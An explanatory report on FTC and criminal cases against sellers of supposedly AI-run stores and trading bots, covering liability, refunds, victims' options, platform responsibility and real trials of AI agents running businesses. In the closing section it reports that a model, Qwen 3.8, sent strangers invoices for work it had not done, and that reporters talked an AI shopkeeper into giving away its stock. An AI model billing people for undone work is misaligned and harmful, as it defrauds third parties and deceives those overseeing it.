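A settlement in one of these cases is therefore weak evidence that the seller's AI was fake, even if it restricts what the seller can claim about AI. According to DLA Piper, the orders against Ascend, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine contain nearly identical clauses about AI. Ecommerce Empire Builders accepted them although the FTC had not charged it over its AI claims.

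### Where the commissioners disagreed

The Operation AI Comply case against Rytr, a writing-tool company, concerned customer reviews rather than promises of income. For $9 or $29 a month, subscribers could generate 43 kinds of text, which included customer reviews until the company withdrew that feature. The FTC found that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. The three commissioners in the majority argued that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive shoppers and that offering the service was unfair in itself.

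Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented because the FTC had not identified any review generated by Rytr that someone had posted. Ferguson wrote that the same theory would make pencils and word processors illegal, since people can use those to write fake reviews too. He accepted that a supplier may be liable for a product with no honest use, or for one it knows a customer will use to deceive.

It is hard to imagine an honest reason for one subscriber to need 10,000 reviews, and Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the drafts seemed likely to be fake "if used." But the majority had not shown that anyone used the drafts, and it gave little weight to people who wanted help writing one honest review.

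On December 22, 2025, the FTC under chairman Ferguson set the settlement aside by a 2–0 vote, with Rytr's consent. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners said the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. Inside Privacy calls the decision the agency's first action to implement the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets it as an attempt to rule out cases based mainly on speculation about how others might misuse a product.

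The disagreement did not extend to companies that deceive their own customers about AI. Ferguson supported the case against DoNotPay the same day he dissented over Rytr. When the FTC dropped the Rytr order, it said it would keep pursuing such companies. Ferguson also opposed the agency's January 2025 proposal to extend the Business Opportunity Rule, but Faye and Zhang say he objected largely to its timing.

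Some income schemes come closer to the disputed question of when a supplier is liable for its customers' deception. Growth Cave's experts allegedly told buyers to promise large earnings in ads for the buyers' own courses. Even under Ferguson's narrower view, someone who supplies misleading sales material can be liable for what others do with it. A company that rents a general chatbot to a dishonest store seller would probably not be liable unless it knew about the deception.

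### When the owner is personally liable

The FTC usually sues the people in charge as well as the company, because a judgment against the company does little if its owner can abandon it and start another. Under the standard Ferguson summarized in his Rytr dissent, an officer is liable for the company's deception if he had some knowledge of the practices and either took part in them or had the authority to control them.

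A person's state of mind matters at this point in an FTC case, but the agency still doesn't have to prove that the owner meant to cheat anyone. Courts have also treated reckless indifference to the truth as knowledge, for example in *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), so throwing away complaints unread doesn't protect an owner.

According to the FTC, Prusinowski was his company's chief executive and sole owner, appeared in its advertisements, signed its contracts and controlled its bank accounts. He often told customers to write to him at his company email, which would have made it hard for him to claim he didn't know about their complaints.

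An owner who works behind a front man, such as Steven Mayer at Lunar, is harder to hold liable. Bank signatures, emails and employee testimony may be the only evidence of who gave the orders. Companies can also try to blame outside promoters. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company is liable for a promoter's deception if the company knew about the deception and either took part in it or let it continue despite having the authority to control it.

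### What prosecutors had to prove about the Autotrader

To convict someone of criminal fraud, prosecutors must prove intent. On August 24, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Japheth Dillman, a co-founder of Block Bits Capital, of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The company said it would make money with an automated cryptocurrency trading program called the "Autotrader." The IRS's *Founder of cryptocurrency trading fund convicted of defrauding investors* (2026) says Dillman defrauded more than 20 investors of nearly $1 million in 2017 and 2018 by telling them the software was complete and working when he knew it was not.

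The original charges show how prosecutors can build such a case by comparing a promoter's claims with the state of the software at the time. According to the IRS's *San Francisco man charged in alleged cryptocurrency investor fraud scheme* (2022), Dillman told several investors in June and July 2017 that the Autotrader was already running and making substantial profits. In August, he wrote in an email that it was being tested and would start trading within a week. Prosecutors alleged that its development had not yet begun.

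Many founders are honestly wrong about when software will be ready, but it is much harder to be honestly wrong about whether a program that doesn't exist has already made a profit. Even the August email included a claim about the present, that testing was under way.

Prosecutors also had a witness from inside the company. David Mata, Dillman's partner in the fund, pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that he testified against Dillman under a plea agreement. Such a witness has a reason to please the prosecution, so documents that support his account are valuable.

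The jury also heard that Dillman and Mata used investors' money to pay themselves and invest in risky crypto ventures, while Dillman told investors that trading had produced significant profits. Belief in the software might explain exaggerating its progress, but it does not easily explain inventing profits to cover losses.

If an engineer had lied to Dillman, and Dillman had sincerely told investors that the Autotrader worked, the claim would have been just as false and just as important to them. It could still have met the FTC's test for deception, but Dillman would have had a good defense to wire fraud. Judge Richard Seeborg is due to sentence him on December 8, 2026. Each count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

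In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove intent for some kinds of securities fraud but only negligence for others. Where intent is required, lower courts generally accept recklessness. Selling unregistered securities is a separate violation that requires no proof of intent or negligence. The SEC also accused Dillman, Mata and Block Bits of this violation, according to Investment Executive's *Crypto fund founder convicted for fraud*.

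### When a store or a bot is an investment contract

A share in a pooled fund like Block Bits is easy to recognize as a security. A store or bot that the buyer owns is harder to classify. Its status usually depends on whether it is an "investment contract" under the Supreme Court's *Howey* test, meaning a common enterprise in which buyers expect profits from the efforts of others.

The facts of *Howey* resemble the sale of an automated store. A Florida company sold strips of its orange groves, mostly to people from other states who knew nothing about growing fruit. Most buyers also signed a contract for a related company to tend the trees, sell the crop and pay them a share of the profit. Each buyer owned a piece of land, but the Court looked at the whole arrangement and held that the company was selling securities.

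In *SEC v. Edwards* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an arrangement can be an investment contract even if it promises a fixed return. Buyers in that case paid about $7,000 for a payphone and leased it back to the seller, which ran it and paid them $82 a month, or 14% a year. A bot seller therefore can't avoid securities law by promising a fixed 6% a month instead of a share of the profits.

To show that an automated store is a security, regulators must prove a "common enterprise," which is usually the difficult part. Some federal courts find one only if the seller pools the buyers' money, which most store sellers do not do. Others require only that each buyer's success depend on the seller's skill. The federal appeals court that covers Florida, where the FTC sued Click Profit, takes this looser view. Click Profit's buyers put up money, let the company run their stores and shared the profit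 with it, so the SEC would have had a reasonable argument that the company was selling securities.

To decide whether a buyer has bought a security, courts ask who makes the decisions that determine whether the business succeeds. If the seller chooses the products and sets the prices, the buyer may well have bought a security, even if they have a small task such as approving a monthly report. A person who buys a course and builds a shop alone probably has not.

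The same reasoning applies to trading bots. A program looks more like ordinary software than a security if the customer buys it, installs it and decides what it trades and when. Many offers are somewhere in between, such as a bot that trades in the customer's own account but follows settings that only the seller can change. A seller who advertises such a bot as completely passive strengthens the argument that the profits are supposed to come from someone else's efforts.

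## How schemes are stopped and what victims recover

A court can halt a seller within days, but buyers usually wait years and recover a small part of what they paid. The FTC's case against Automators took six and a half months from filing to a signed settlement. By late November 2026, 33 months after the settlement, the FTC's page on the case still mentioned no refunds.

### From the filing to the final order

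The FTC sued Automators on August 8, 2023, and asked the same day for a temporary restraining order, supporting the request with 23 attachments. The request was *ex parte*, meaning that the judge would decide before hearing from the defendants. The FTC also commonly asks courts to seal such filings, because a seller who sees the suit on a public docket can empty a bank account in minutes. On August 11, the court granted the order, froze the defendants' assets and put a temporary receiver in charge of the companies.

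A temporary restraining order normally lasts two weeks unless the court extends it, so the FTC next needs a preliminary injunction, which stays in force until the case ends. The *Order Granting Joint Motion to Enter Stipulated Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2023) sets out the test. The plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely without an injunction, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. The Automators defendants agreed to the injunction on September 8, so the FTC did not have to argue these points, but they reserved the right to contest the agency's later demands.

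The freeze covered personal assets as well as the companies' money. The defendants could not open a safe deposit box, use a company credit card or cash a customer's check, and they had to ask the court for living expenses. The injunction also imposed duties on outsiders holding the defendants' money or records, including banks, card processors and the companies that ran stores for Automators' clients. These duties matter because processors often keep part of a seller's card revenue in reserve against disputes. The final order added those reserves to the money available for buyers.

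In a final order signed in February 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California entered a judgment of $21,765,902.65 against the companies and their three owners, Roman Cresto, John Cresto and Andrew Chapman (*Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment*, 2024). The defendants surrendered the companies' assets to the receiver and many personal accounts to the FTC, including brokerage accounts, Venmo, several cryptocurrency exchanges, and balances at two gambling sites, Bovada and Rollbit.

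The receiver had to wind down the companies, sell their assets and pay the net proceeds to the FTC. It could also sue people who had received the companies' money improperly. A receiver charges by the hour and takes its fee from the assets it collects, so a long search for a small account can reduce what buyers recover. The order gave the receiver 180 days to file its final report.

Once the money arrives, the FTC decides who should get it and usually divides it in proportion to each person's loss. Under most of its court orders, the agency sends the money to the US Treasury if there is too little for meaningful refunds, according to the FTC's explanation of the program. Any money left after the refunds also goes to the Treasury.

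### Why the FTC needs a broken rule to win refunds

Until 2021 the FTC could seek refunds in almost any deception case. It sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes permanent injunctions, and for decades courts had read it as also letting them make defendants return money. Scott Tucker, who ran a payday-lending business, challenged a $1.27 billion repayment order based on that reading. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, holding that "injunction" in section 13(b) does not include refunds. Section 19 of the act does allow refunds, but only under certain conditions, and the Court reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have written those conditions if the FTC could avoid them by suing under section 13(b).

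Under Section 19 of the FTC Act, the agency can go straight to court for refunds, cancelled contracts or damages if the seller broke an FTC rule about unfair or deceptive practices. If the seller only broke the general ban on deception, the agency must first win a case before its own administrative tribunal, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This can take years, and the agency may have no power to freeze the money at the start.

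The Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers to give buyers a one-page disclosure form, therefore matters a great deal in these cases. A seller who promises a self-running store without providing the form has broken the rule, so the FTC can use section 19, the faster route to recovering money. The FTC sued Automators, Ascend, Ecommerce Empire Builders and Growth Cave under both section 13(b) and section 19, in effect using the first for the ban and the second for the money. It can also rely on its telemarketing rule, as it did for Air AI's Access Card, or on statutes whose violation counts as breaking a rule.

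Section 19 has a three-year time limit, so a seller who has operated for six years may owe refunds for only three. This may be one reason the judgment against Ecommerce Empire Builders was $9.8 million when the FTC had alleged at least $14.3 million in sales, though the company may also have refunded some buyers earlier. Refunds are also harder to win from sellers of trading lessons, because the Business Opportunity Rule may not cover them. The SEC and the CFTC have their own powers to recover money, so *AMG* did not weaken cases against trading-bot funds.

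### What eight sellers gave up

The table compares the FTC's allegations with the results. "None known" in the last column means no refund announcement is known, but the FTC may have begun sending money in some of these cases. The settlement orders generally list accounts and property without giving their value.

| Seller | Alleged losses or sales | Judgment | Surrendered | Ban | Refunds by early December 2026 |
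|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automators | $22 million | $21.8 million (February 2024) | Company assets and personal accounts worth "millions" | Marketplace stores and coaching about them; one owner exempt | None on the FTC's case page |
| Ascend Ecom | At least $25 million | $25 million (August 2025) | Proceeds of two properties, company assets and personal accounts | Business opportunities and business coaching | None known |
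| Ecommerce Empire Builders | At least $14.3 million | $9.8 million (May 2025) | A rental property, four Rolex watches, company assets and personal accounts | Business opportunities | None known |
| FBA Machine | At least $15.9 million | $15.7 million (July 2025) | Several accounts and the proceeds of a property sale | Business opportunities | None known |
| Ecom Genie | At least $13.9 million (July 2025) | Not known | Not known | Not known | None known |
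| Click Profit | "Millions"; at least $14 million in a press report | $13.6 million and $7.3 million against two groups of defendants (August 2025, proposed) | Cash, real estate and personal property | Business opportunities | None known |
| Growth Cave | About $50 million | $48.6 million against founder Lucas Lee-Tyson and two companies (January 2026) | Business accounts, most of his investments and his interest in a house | Business opportunities and credit repair | None known |
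| Air AI | About $19 million | $18 million (March 2026) | $50,000 | Business opportunities | None known |

Air AI's settlement comes to 26 cents for every $100 the company allegedly took. If the company had 1,000 buyers, an equal share would be $50 before costs, and the FTC might reasonably decide that such small payments are not worth sending. A federal court in Florida has ruled against Profitable Automation, one of the Ecom Genie group's companies, but the final sum owed by the whole group is unclear.

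In DK Automation, an older case, the FTC sent $2.8 million in refunds to 890 people, an average of about $3,150 each. The refunds totaled about 5% of the judgment and began 16 months after the FTC sued, even though the defendants had settled at the start.

FBA Stores, which seems unrelated to FBA Machine, sold workshops about Amazon stores under the name "Amazing Wealth System" and settled in 2018. The FTC later sent $9.1 million to 13,348 of its customers. WMAR, a Baltimore television station, reported that the judgment was $102 million and the average refund $684.24. Buyers of another program, "Blueprint to Wealth", probably got less. The last of its sellers settled in September 2024, nine months after the FTC announced that a court had halted the business. The FTC said the defendants owed "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and sent payments to 4,208 people, who would have received an average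 of about $240 each even if the total had been $1 million.

### Suspended judgments

A large judgment may bring in only a small payment because, in most cases, the defendants have already spent the money. The FTC gets sworn financial statements, takes most of what the defendants still have, and suspends the rest of the judgment. The Automators defendants submitted their statements in August and September 2023, and the Cresto brothers submitted revised versions that autumn. If a court finds that one of them hid or undervalued a significant asset, that person owes the whole judgment, minus earlier payments, plus interest from the date of the order.

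The order would also make it very difficult for an owner to erase this debt by filing for bankruptcy, because the defendants agreed that the FTC could treat its allegations as true in later civil litigation to collect the judgment.

The Growth Cave case shows how an agency collects when a founder still has money. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026) required Lee-Tyson to sell his house, at auction if necessary, to keep paying the mortgage until the sale, and to liquidate four brokerage accounts. He could keep $100,000, and taxes and early-withdrawal penalties came out before the FTC received its share. How much buyers recover depends on the equity in the house and the after-tax value of the accounts.

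Money that a defendant has passed to someone else is harder to reach. The FTC can name the recipient as a "relief defendant," a person who is not accused of wrongdoing but has no right to keep the proceeds. The FTC said in its settlement announcement that it did this with the wife of Bratislav Rozenfeld, the owner of FBA Machine. In the Ecommerce Empire Builders case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) lists an account that Peter Prusinowski held jointly with Kellie Prusinowski among those surrendered.

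Suspending judgments that sellers cannot pay weakens deterrence most for those who spend the proceeds fastest. A seller who has spent the money on travel and restaurants has nothing left to surrender, while one who saved it loses it.

### Do bans keep sellers out?

The bans differ in what they would let a returning seller do. The Crestos may not sell marketplace stores or coaching about them, but they could still sell a license to an AI phone agent, as long as they had evidence for any earnings claim. Chapman and his company are not banned. Ascend's owners accepted a much wider ban on all business opportunities and business coaching programs in *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025). Prusinowski may not sell business opportunities but may still sell coaching. Growth Cave's founder may not even own a share of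 a company that sells business opportunities.

No one banned in these eight cases is publicly known to have gone back to the business. This is weak evidence that bans work, because most of the bans are less than two years old and a seller who returned would probably use a front man, as Steven Mayer had done before the FTC sued him.

Sellers in other fields have started new schemes while under court orders. Andris Pukke was subject to an order from an FTC case about AmeriDebt, a credit-counseling company, when he helped run the Sanctuary Belize real-estate scheme. In 2022, after *AMG*, a federal appeals court ruled that section 13(b) could not be used to award money in the Sanctuary Belize case. It still upheld the $120.2 million judgment because Pukke and others had violated the AmeriDebt order, and courts can make people who disobey their orders compensate the victims. A court order banning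 a seller of AI stores gives the FTC the same way to seek compensation if the seller violates it.

The FTC's well-publicized case against DK Automation evidently did not deter the Crestos or Mayer. The Crestos started Automators in January 2023, two months after the FTC announced the case, and Mayer launched Ecom Genie that April. Such cases may have deterred other sellers, but nobody can count the people who considered selling automated stores and decided against it.

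### The "AI supercomputer" and prison sentences

Brent Kovar owned Profit Connect, a Las Vegas company that supposedly used AI software on a supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency and verify transactions. On August 24, 2026, after a nine-day trial, a federal jury convicted him of 11 counts of wire fraud, two of mail fraud and two of money laundering. According to the IRS's *Jury convicts Las Vegas business owner of cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme* (2026), he took $24 million from at least 400 investors between late 2017 and July 2021. He promised them fixed returns of 15% to 30% a year and a 100% money-back guarantee.

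The fraud the IRS describes concerns money, so prosecutors did not need to prove that no computer existed. According to the agency, Kovar knew that the company was unprofitable, that it had none of the hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency reserves he claimed, and that it could not honor the guarantee. He used investors' money to make Ponzi payments and buy himself a house. He also falsely claimed that the FDIC insured the investment.

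*Las Vegas Crypto Con Man Gets 12 Years* (McClallen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Judge Jennifer Dorsey had sentenced Kovar to 12 years in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly 22 years (262 months), according to the Ukrainian news report *Власника фірми з Лас-Вегаса засудили до 12 років тюрми за криптопіраміду* (InternetUA, 2026).

Prison sentences do not rise consistently with the amount taken. Eddy Alexandre of EminiFX raised ten times as much as Kovar and received nine years. He had pleaded guilty to a single count with a ten-year maximum, while Kovar was convicted at trial on 15 counts. Travis Ford, who ran the crypto trading firm Wolf Capital, raised $9.4 million from about 2,800 investors and received five years, according to the Justice Department's *Cryptocurrency Investment Firm Founder Sentenced to Five Years in Prison*.

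Prison deters some people, but probably less than one might expect from these numbers, because it comes late. BehindMLM's *Brent Kovar indicted on Profit Connect fraud charges* recounts that the SEC had filed a civil suit over Profit Connect by the summer of 2021. The jury's verdict came five years later. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters more than the length of the sentence. For some offenders, neither seems to be enough. The IRS's *Convicted Ponzi schemer and co-conspirator sentenced to 37 years and 12 years* (2025) describes a New Jersey man who, after two convictions for defrauding investors of over $230 million, caused losses of more than $44 million in another scheme, which had no AI product.

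Victims are unlikely to recover much through criminal restitution, the repayment a judge orders at sentencing. The judge ordered Ford to repay just over $170,000, less than 2% of what his firm had raised, though he also had to forfeit more than $1 million. An investment adviser in New York owes $364 million and pays $100 a month, according to InvestmentNews' *Defrauded funds fail to seize convicted advisor's $5.1M in accounts* (2026). In September 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let four victims take his retirement, insurance and investment accounts, because the sentencing judge had set a payment schedule instead of making the whole debt due at once.

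### What a victim can do, in order

A buyer who has just realized that an offer was false has the best chance of recovering money in the first few days.

1. Save the evidence. The buyer should download the contract, invoices, advertisements, messages and account balances, and export the sales and payout reports from any store while the login still works. This returns nothing by itself, but the other steps depend on it.

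2. Dispute card charges and ask the bank to recall transfers. The holder of a consumer credit card has 60 days from the first statement showing a charge to dispute it in writing under federal law. The card networks' own deadlines are often longer. This step offers the best chance of recovering most of a payment, especially if the seller delivered nothing. The chance falls if the seller can produce a signed contract and evidence of some work. Business credit cards, which Growth Cave's customers were told to apply for, lack most of the federal dispute rights. With a bank transfer, the buyer should also contact the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center immediately. The FBI said its recovery team froze about two-thirds of the money in the cases it took on in 2024, but these mostly involved very recent transfers. After several weeks, or with cryptocurrency, the chance is close to zero.

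3. Report the seller to the FTC and the state attorney general, and to the SEC or the CFTC if the offer was an investment. None of them acts as the buyer's lawyer, so a report rarely brings a refund directly. It can help an agency decide to open a case, and it gives the agency the buyer's current address if refunds follow.

4. File a claim if a court has appointed a receiver. In FTC cases, buyers often need not apply, because the agency pays from the seller's customer records. Investors in a failed fund usually must. Profit Connect's receiver sent a postcard and an email to each investor's last known addresses and allowed 90 days for claims, according to BehindMLM's *Profit Connect victim claims procedure approved*. An investor who had moved could easily have missed it. The chance of getting something is good once a receiver holds money, but the amount varies widely.

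5. Refuse any offer to recover the money for an advance fee. The chance that such a payment returns anything is practically nil, and the victim loses the fee as well.

Profit Connect's investors did unusually well at the fourth step. Two distributions have covered about 45.6% of approved claims, according to Whale Alert's *Profit Connect owner sentenced to 12 years for $24M crypto Ponzi scheme* (2026), a brief summary of another outlet's report. The figure excludes people who never filed a claim or whose claims the receiver rejected, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% in the DK Automation case.

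People who sell fake recovery services often know whom to call, because lists of fraud victims are valuable. For this reason, the Automators order bars the defendants from selling or using their customers' details. The caller may pose as an FTC employee, a receiver or a blockchain investigator who claims to have located the money. The FTC never charges for a refund, and its telemarketing rule bars recovery firms from taking payment until seven business days after the customer has received the money, with an exception for licensed attorneys.

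A victim can also sue or start arbitration, which makes most sense when the seller is still operating and has money. Some Click Profit buyers got partial refunds after hiring lawyers. A judgment is worth little against someone like Rozenfeld, who allegedly didn't pay the judgments his customers won. Once a court has frozen a seller's assets, a victim who sues individually usually cannot collect before the other victims.

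Some victims save more by deducting the loss on their taxes than they receive in refunds. A buyer who lost $50,000 would have received about $2,600 at DK Automation's refund rate of about 5%. If they could deduct the whole loss from income taxed at 22%, they would save $11,000. Not everyone qualifies for the deduction, so a victim with a large loss should ask a tax adviser before the filing deadline.

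### The firms that carry the schemes

A seller of automated stores needs an advertising platform to find buyers, a payment processor to charge their cards, a marketplace for the stores, and often a lender. These firms have more money than the seller and can see warning signs before a court can.

The best evidence about advertising platforms comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold.

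Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 10% estimate was rough and included too much, but it gave no corrected figure. It said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The drop in reports could mean that there were fewer scams or that users found them harder to recognize. The $16 billion also covers illegal gambling and banned medical products, and Reuters gave no separate figure for income schemes.

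A 95% threshold for banning advertisers is very high when the harm falls on other people, although a wrong ban can ruin a small business. If a platform's system gives 1,000 advertisers an 80% probability of fraud, and the system is accurate, letting them all continue protects 200 honest advertisers and leaves 800 fraudulent ones in business. The platform could instead hold their advertisements until each advertiser proves who it is. Charging them more may drive some away, but it gives the platform a larger share of what the rest take from victims.

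In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on advertisement optimization, the automated process that decides who sees which advertisement. An advertiser chooses a goal, such as completed "apply now" forms, and the system shows the advertisement to people likely to fill them in. For a passive-income scheme, those may well be people who need money urgently. Reuters reported that Meta users who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more, because the system treated the click as a sign of interest. The FTC's request does not bind anyone, and any rule that follows could take years.

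US law makes it hard for buyers to recover losses from a platform, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects websites from liability for what others, including advertisers, post. But in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed users to pursue a claim that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against scam advertisements. The court did not decide whether Meta had broken that promise.

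Payment processors can see how many customers dispute a seller's charges, and under the telemarketing rule they can be liable if they help a seller while knowing that the seller is breaking the rule or deliberately avoiding finding out. In a debt-relief case unrelated to AI, part of the more than $5 million in refunds came from the payment company BlueSnap, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Begins Sending Refunds to Victims of Debt Relief Scheme*. Buyers can recover more from a solvent processor than from a large judgment against an insolvent seller. However, processors may respond to this liability by refusing whole categories of small businesses, including honest ones.

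Lenders can bear some of the loss too. Under the FTC's Holder Rule, a consumer loan arranged by a seller must let the borrower raise the same complaints against the lender as against the seller. A person who borrowed $17,000 for a worthless course might be able to stop paying the loan and recover earlier payments. But the rule covers only purchases for personal or household use, and a lender may argue that a loan to start a business falls outside it.

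Amazon and Walmart collected fees from the stores, but they also closed many of them, and Amazon's sales data was the most useful evidence in the Click Profit case. Closing a store protects shoppers but does not help the owner, who has already paid. A marketplace could help more by asking new sellers whether they have paid a company to run their account and, if so, showing them how often that company's stores are suspended.

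Other governments are shifting more of the cost of fraud to banks and online platforms. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims tricked into sending a transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This requirement excludes ordinary disputes with a supplier, so a bank might refuse to reimburse a buyer whose seller opened a store that then failed. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would make online platforms repay banks for certain refunds to victims if the platforms had been told about fraudulent content and left it up.

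## How to judge income claims when the AI agent is real

AI agents can now do a good deal of the work that sellers of passive income have long promised. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that uses real paid freelance projects to measure how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model scored 41.3%, and no other model in the comparison scored above 21.3%.

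A seller could quote the 41.3% accurately and still mislead people. In the test, the agent gets a project that a client has already described and agreed to pay for, but a new business has to find its clients. The agent also fell short on 58.7% of the projects, so an owner would have to check every result or expect many refund requests.

### Shops run by AI agents

In early 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, began testing an AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. The shop lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month. Anthropic reported that the agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and gave discounts to people who pressed for them. The agent also passed up $100 for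 a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses had mostly disappeared by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). However, the agents still needed people to stock the shelves and get them out of trouble with customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs also kept improving the system, which an ordinary buyer would have to pay someone to do.

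Customers who tried to exploit the agent succeeded. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that, in another installation, Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its entire inventory. An owner who sells to the public cannot assume that customers will not try the same thing.

Andon Labs then opened larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely. A visitor in September 2026 found no customers and a shop losing money fast. In Stockholm, Andon's AI-run café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the café's revenue does not exceed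 its token costs, the fees for running the AI model. Both businesses also pay people to do physical work (Fortune, 2026).

Results look much better in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. In September 2026, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with $15,515 on average. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, or about four times as much. The score is the final bank balance, and Andon lists the cost of running the model separately. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text), which would cost $600 to $1,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million.

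### Starting a business from nothing

The trial that most resembles the sales pitch began on November 30, 2026. Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The agents had bank accounts, card payments, web hosting and email. They could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results by model.

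| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little on advertising. Its predecessor had led the simulated vending test, which suggests that a high score with simulated customers is weak evidence that a model can find real ones.

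In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the business with the most revenue also lost the most money. Same Day Funeral Programs, run by Claude, took in $338 from two sales and lost $503. A seller could truthfully advertise that an AI agent had made $338 in its first 77 hours, and a careless reader would mistake that revenue for profit.

Every sale came through Google ads. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, and if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and come close to breaking even, with a total loss of about $70. Most new businesses lose money in their first three days, whoever runs them, so this trial cannot show how the agents would do over a year. It is still evidence against promises of almost immediate income.

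Two earlier trials by Bottleneck Labs, a research group, also produced no revenue. In the first, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours and $350 to grow an existing phone app. The app went from 61 users to 66, and the agent's cash fell by $99.50. The reported loss of $447 presumably includes the cost of the model. In the second trial, in September 2026, the group gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The group's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents used about $2,800 worth of computing and spent $360 on everything else. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs voided.

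### A trading contest with real money

In October 2025 a research firm called Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency without human help. The contest, Alpha Arena, used perpetual contracts, which have no expiry date and let traders bet on a coin's price with borrowed money. The models received the same prompts and traded for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

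ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four models lost between 42% and 59%. Together the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $42,300, a loss of almost 30%.

DeepSeek's return depended heavily on when someone checked it. It gained over 35% in the opening days, according to Blockhead's *AI Models Battle in Live Crypto Trading Competition* (2025), but finished about 5% ahead. Someone selling a DeepSeek trading bot during those early days could have advertised the 35% gain with a genuine account statement.

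These models are now a year old, and current ones may trade better. Even with new models, the contest would be weak evidence, because two weeks of risky bets show very little about skill. The losses therefore do not prove that the losing models trade worse than chance.

### Agents that trade for consumers

Consumers no longer need to buy a trading bot from a stranger. At the end of September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) explains that a customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock. The agent trades from a dedicated account, and the customer can cap the size of its trades or require approval for each one. Customers pay a fee based on use for most models.

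Robinhood has let customers connect AI agents themselves since May, and more than 150,000 have opened accounts for those agents. eToro, Public and Coinbase offer similar connections.

Claims that software will do the work for you used to be a useful warning sign, but honest companies now make them too. Robinhood says an agent can run an overnight strategy "to look for opportunities while you sleep," nearly the same words DK Automation used about the trading bot it sold in 2022. Growth Cave's founder promised customers results "without you having to lift a single finger," and *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) uses a similar phrase in a headline about real products. The remaining difference is whether the seller promises a return. Robinhood's statement describes only what the software does, whereas DK Automation also told buyers what return to expect.

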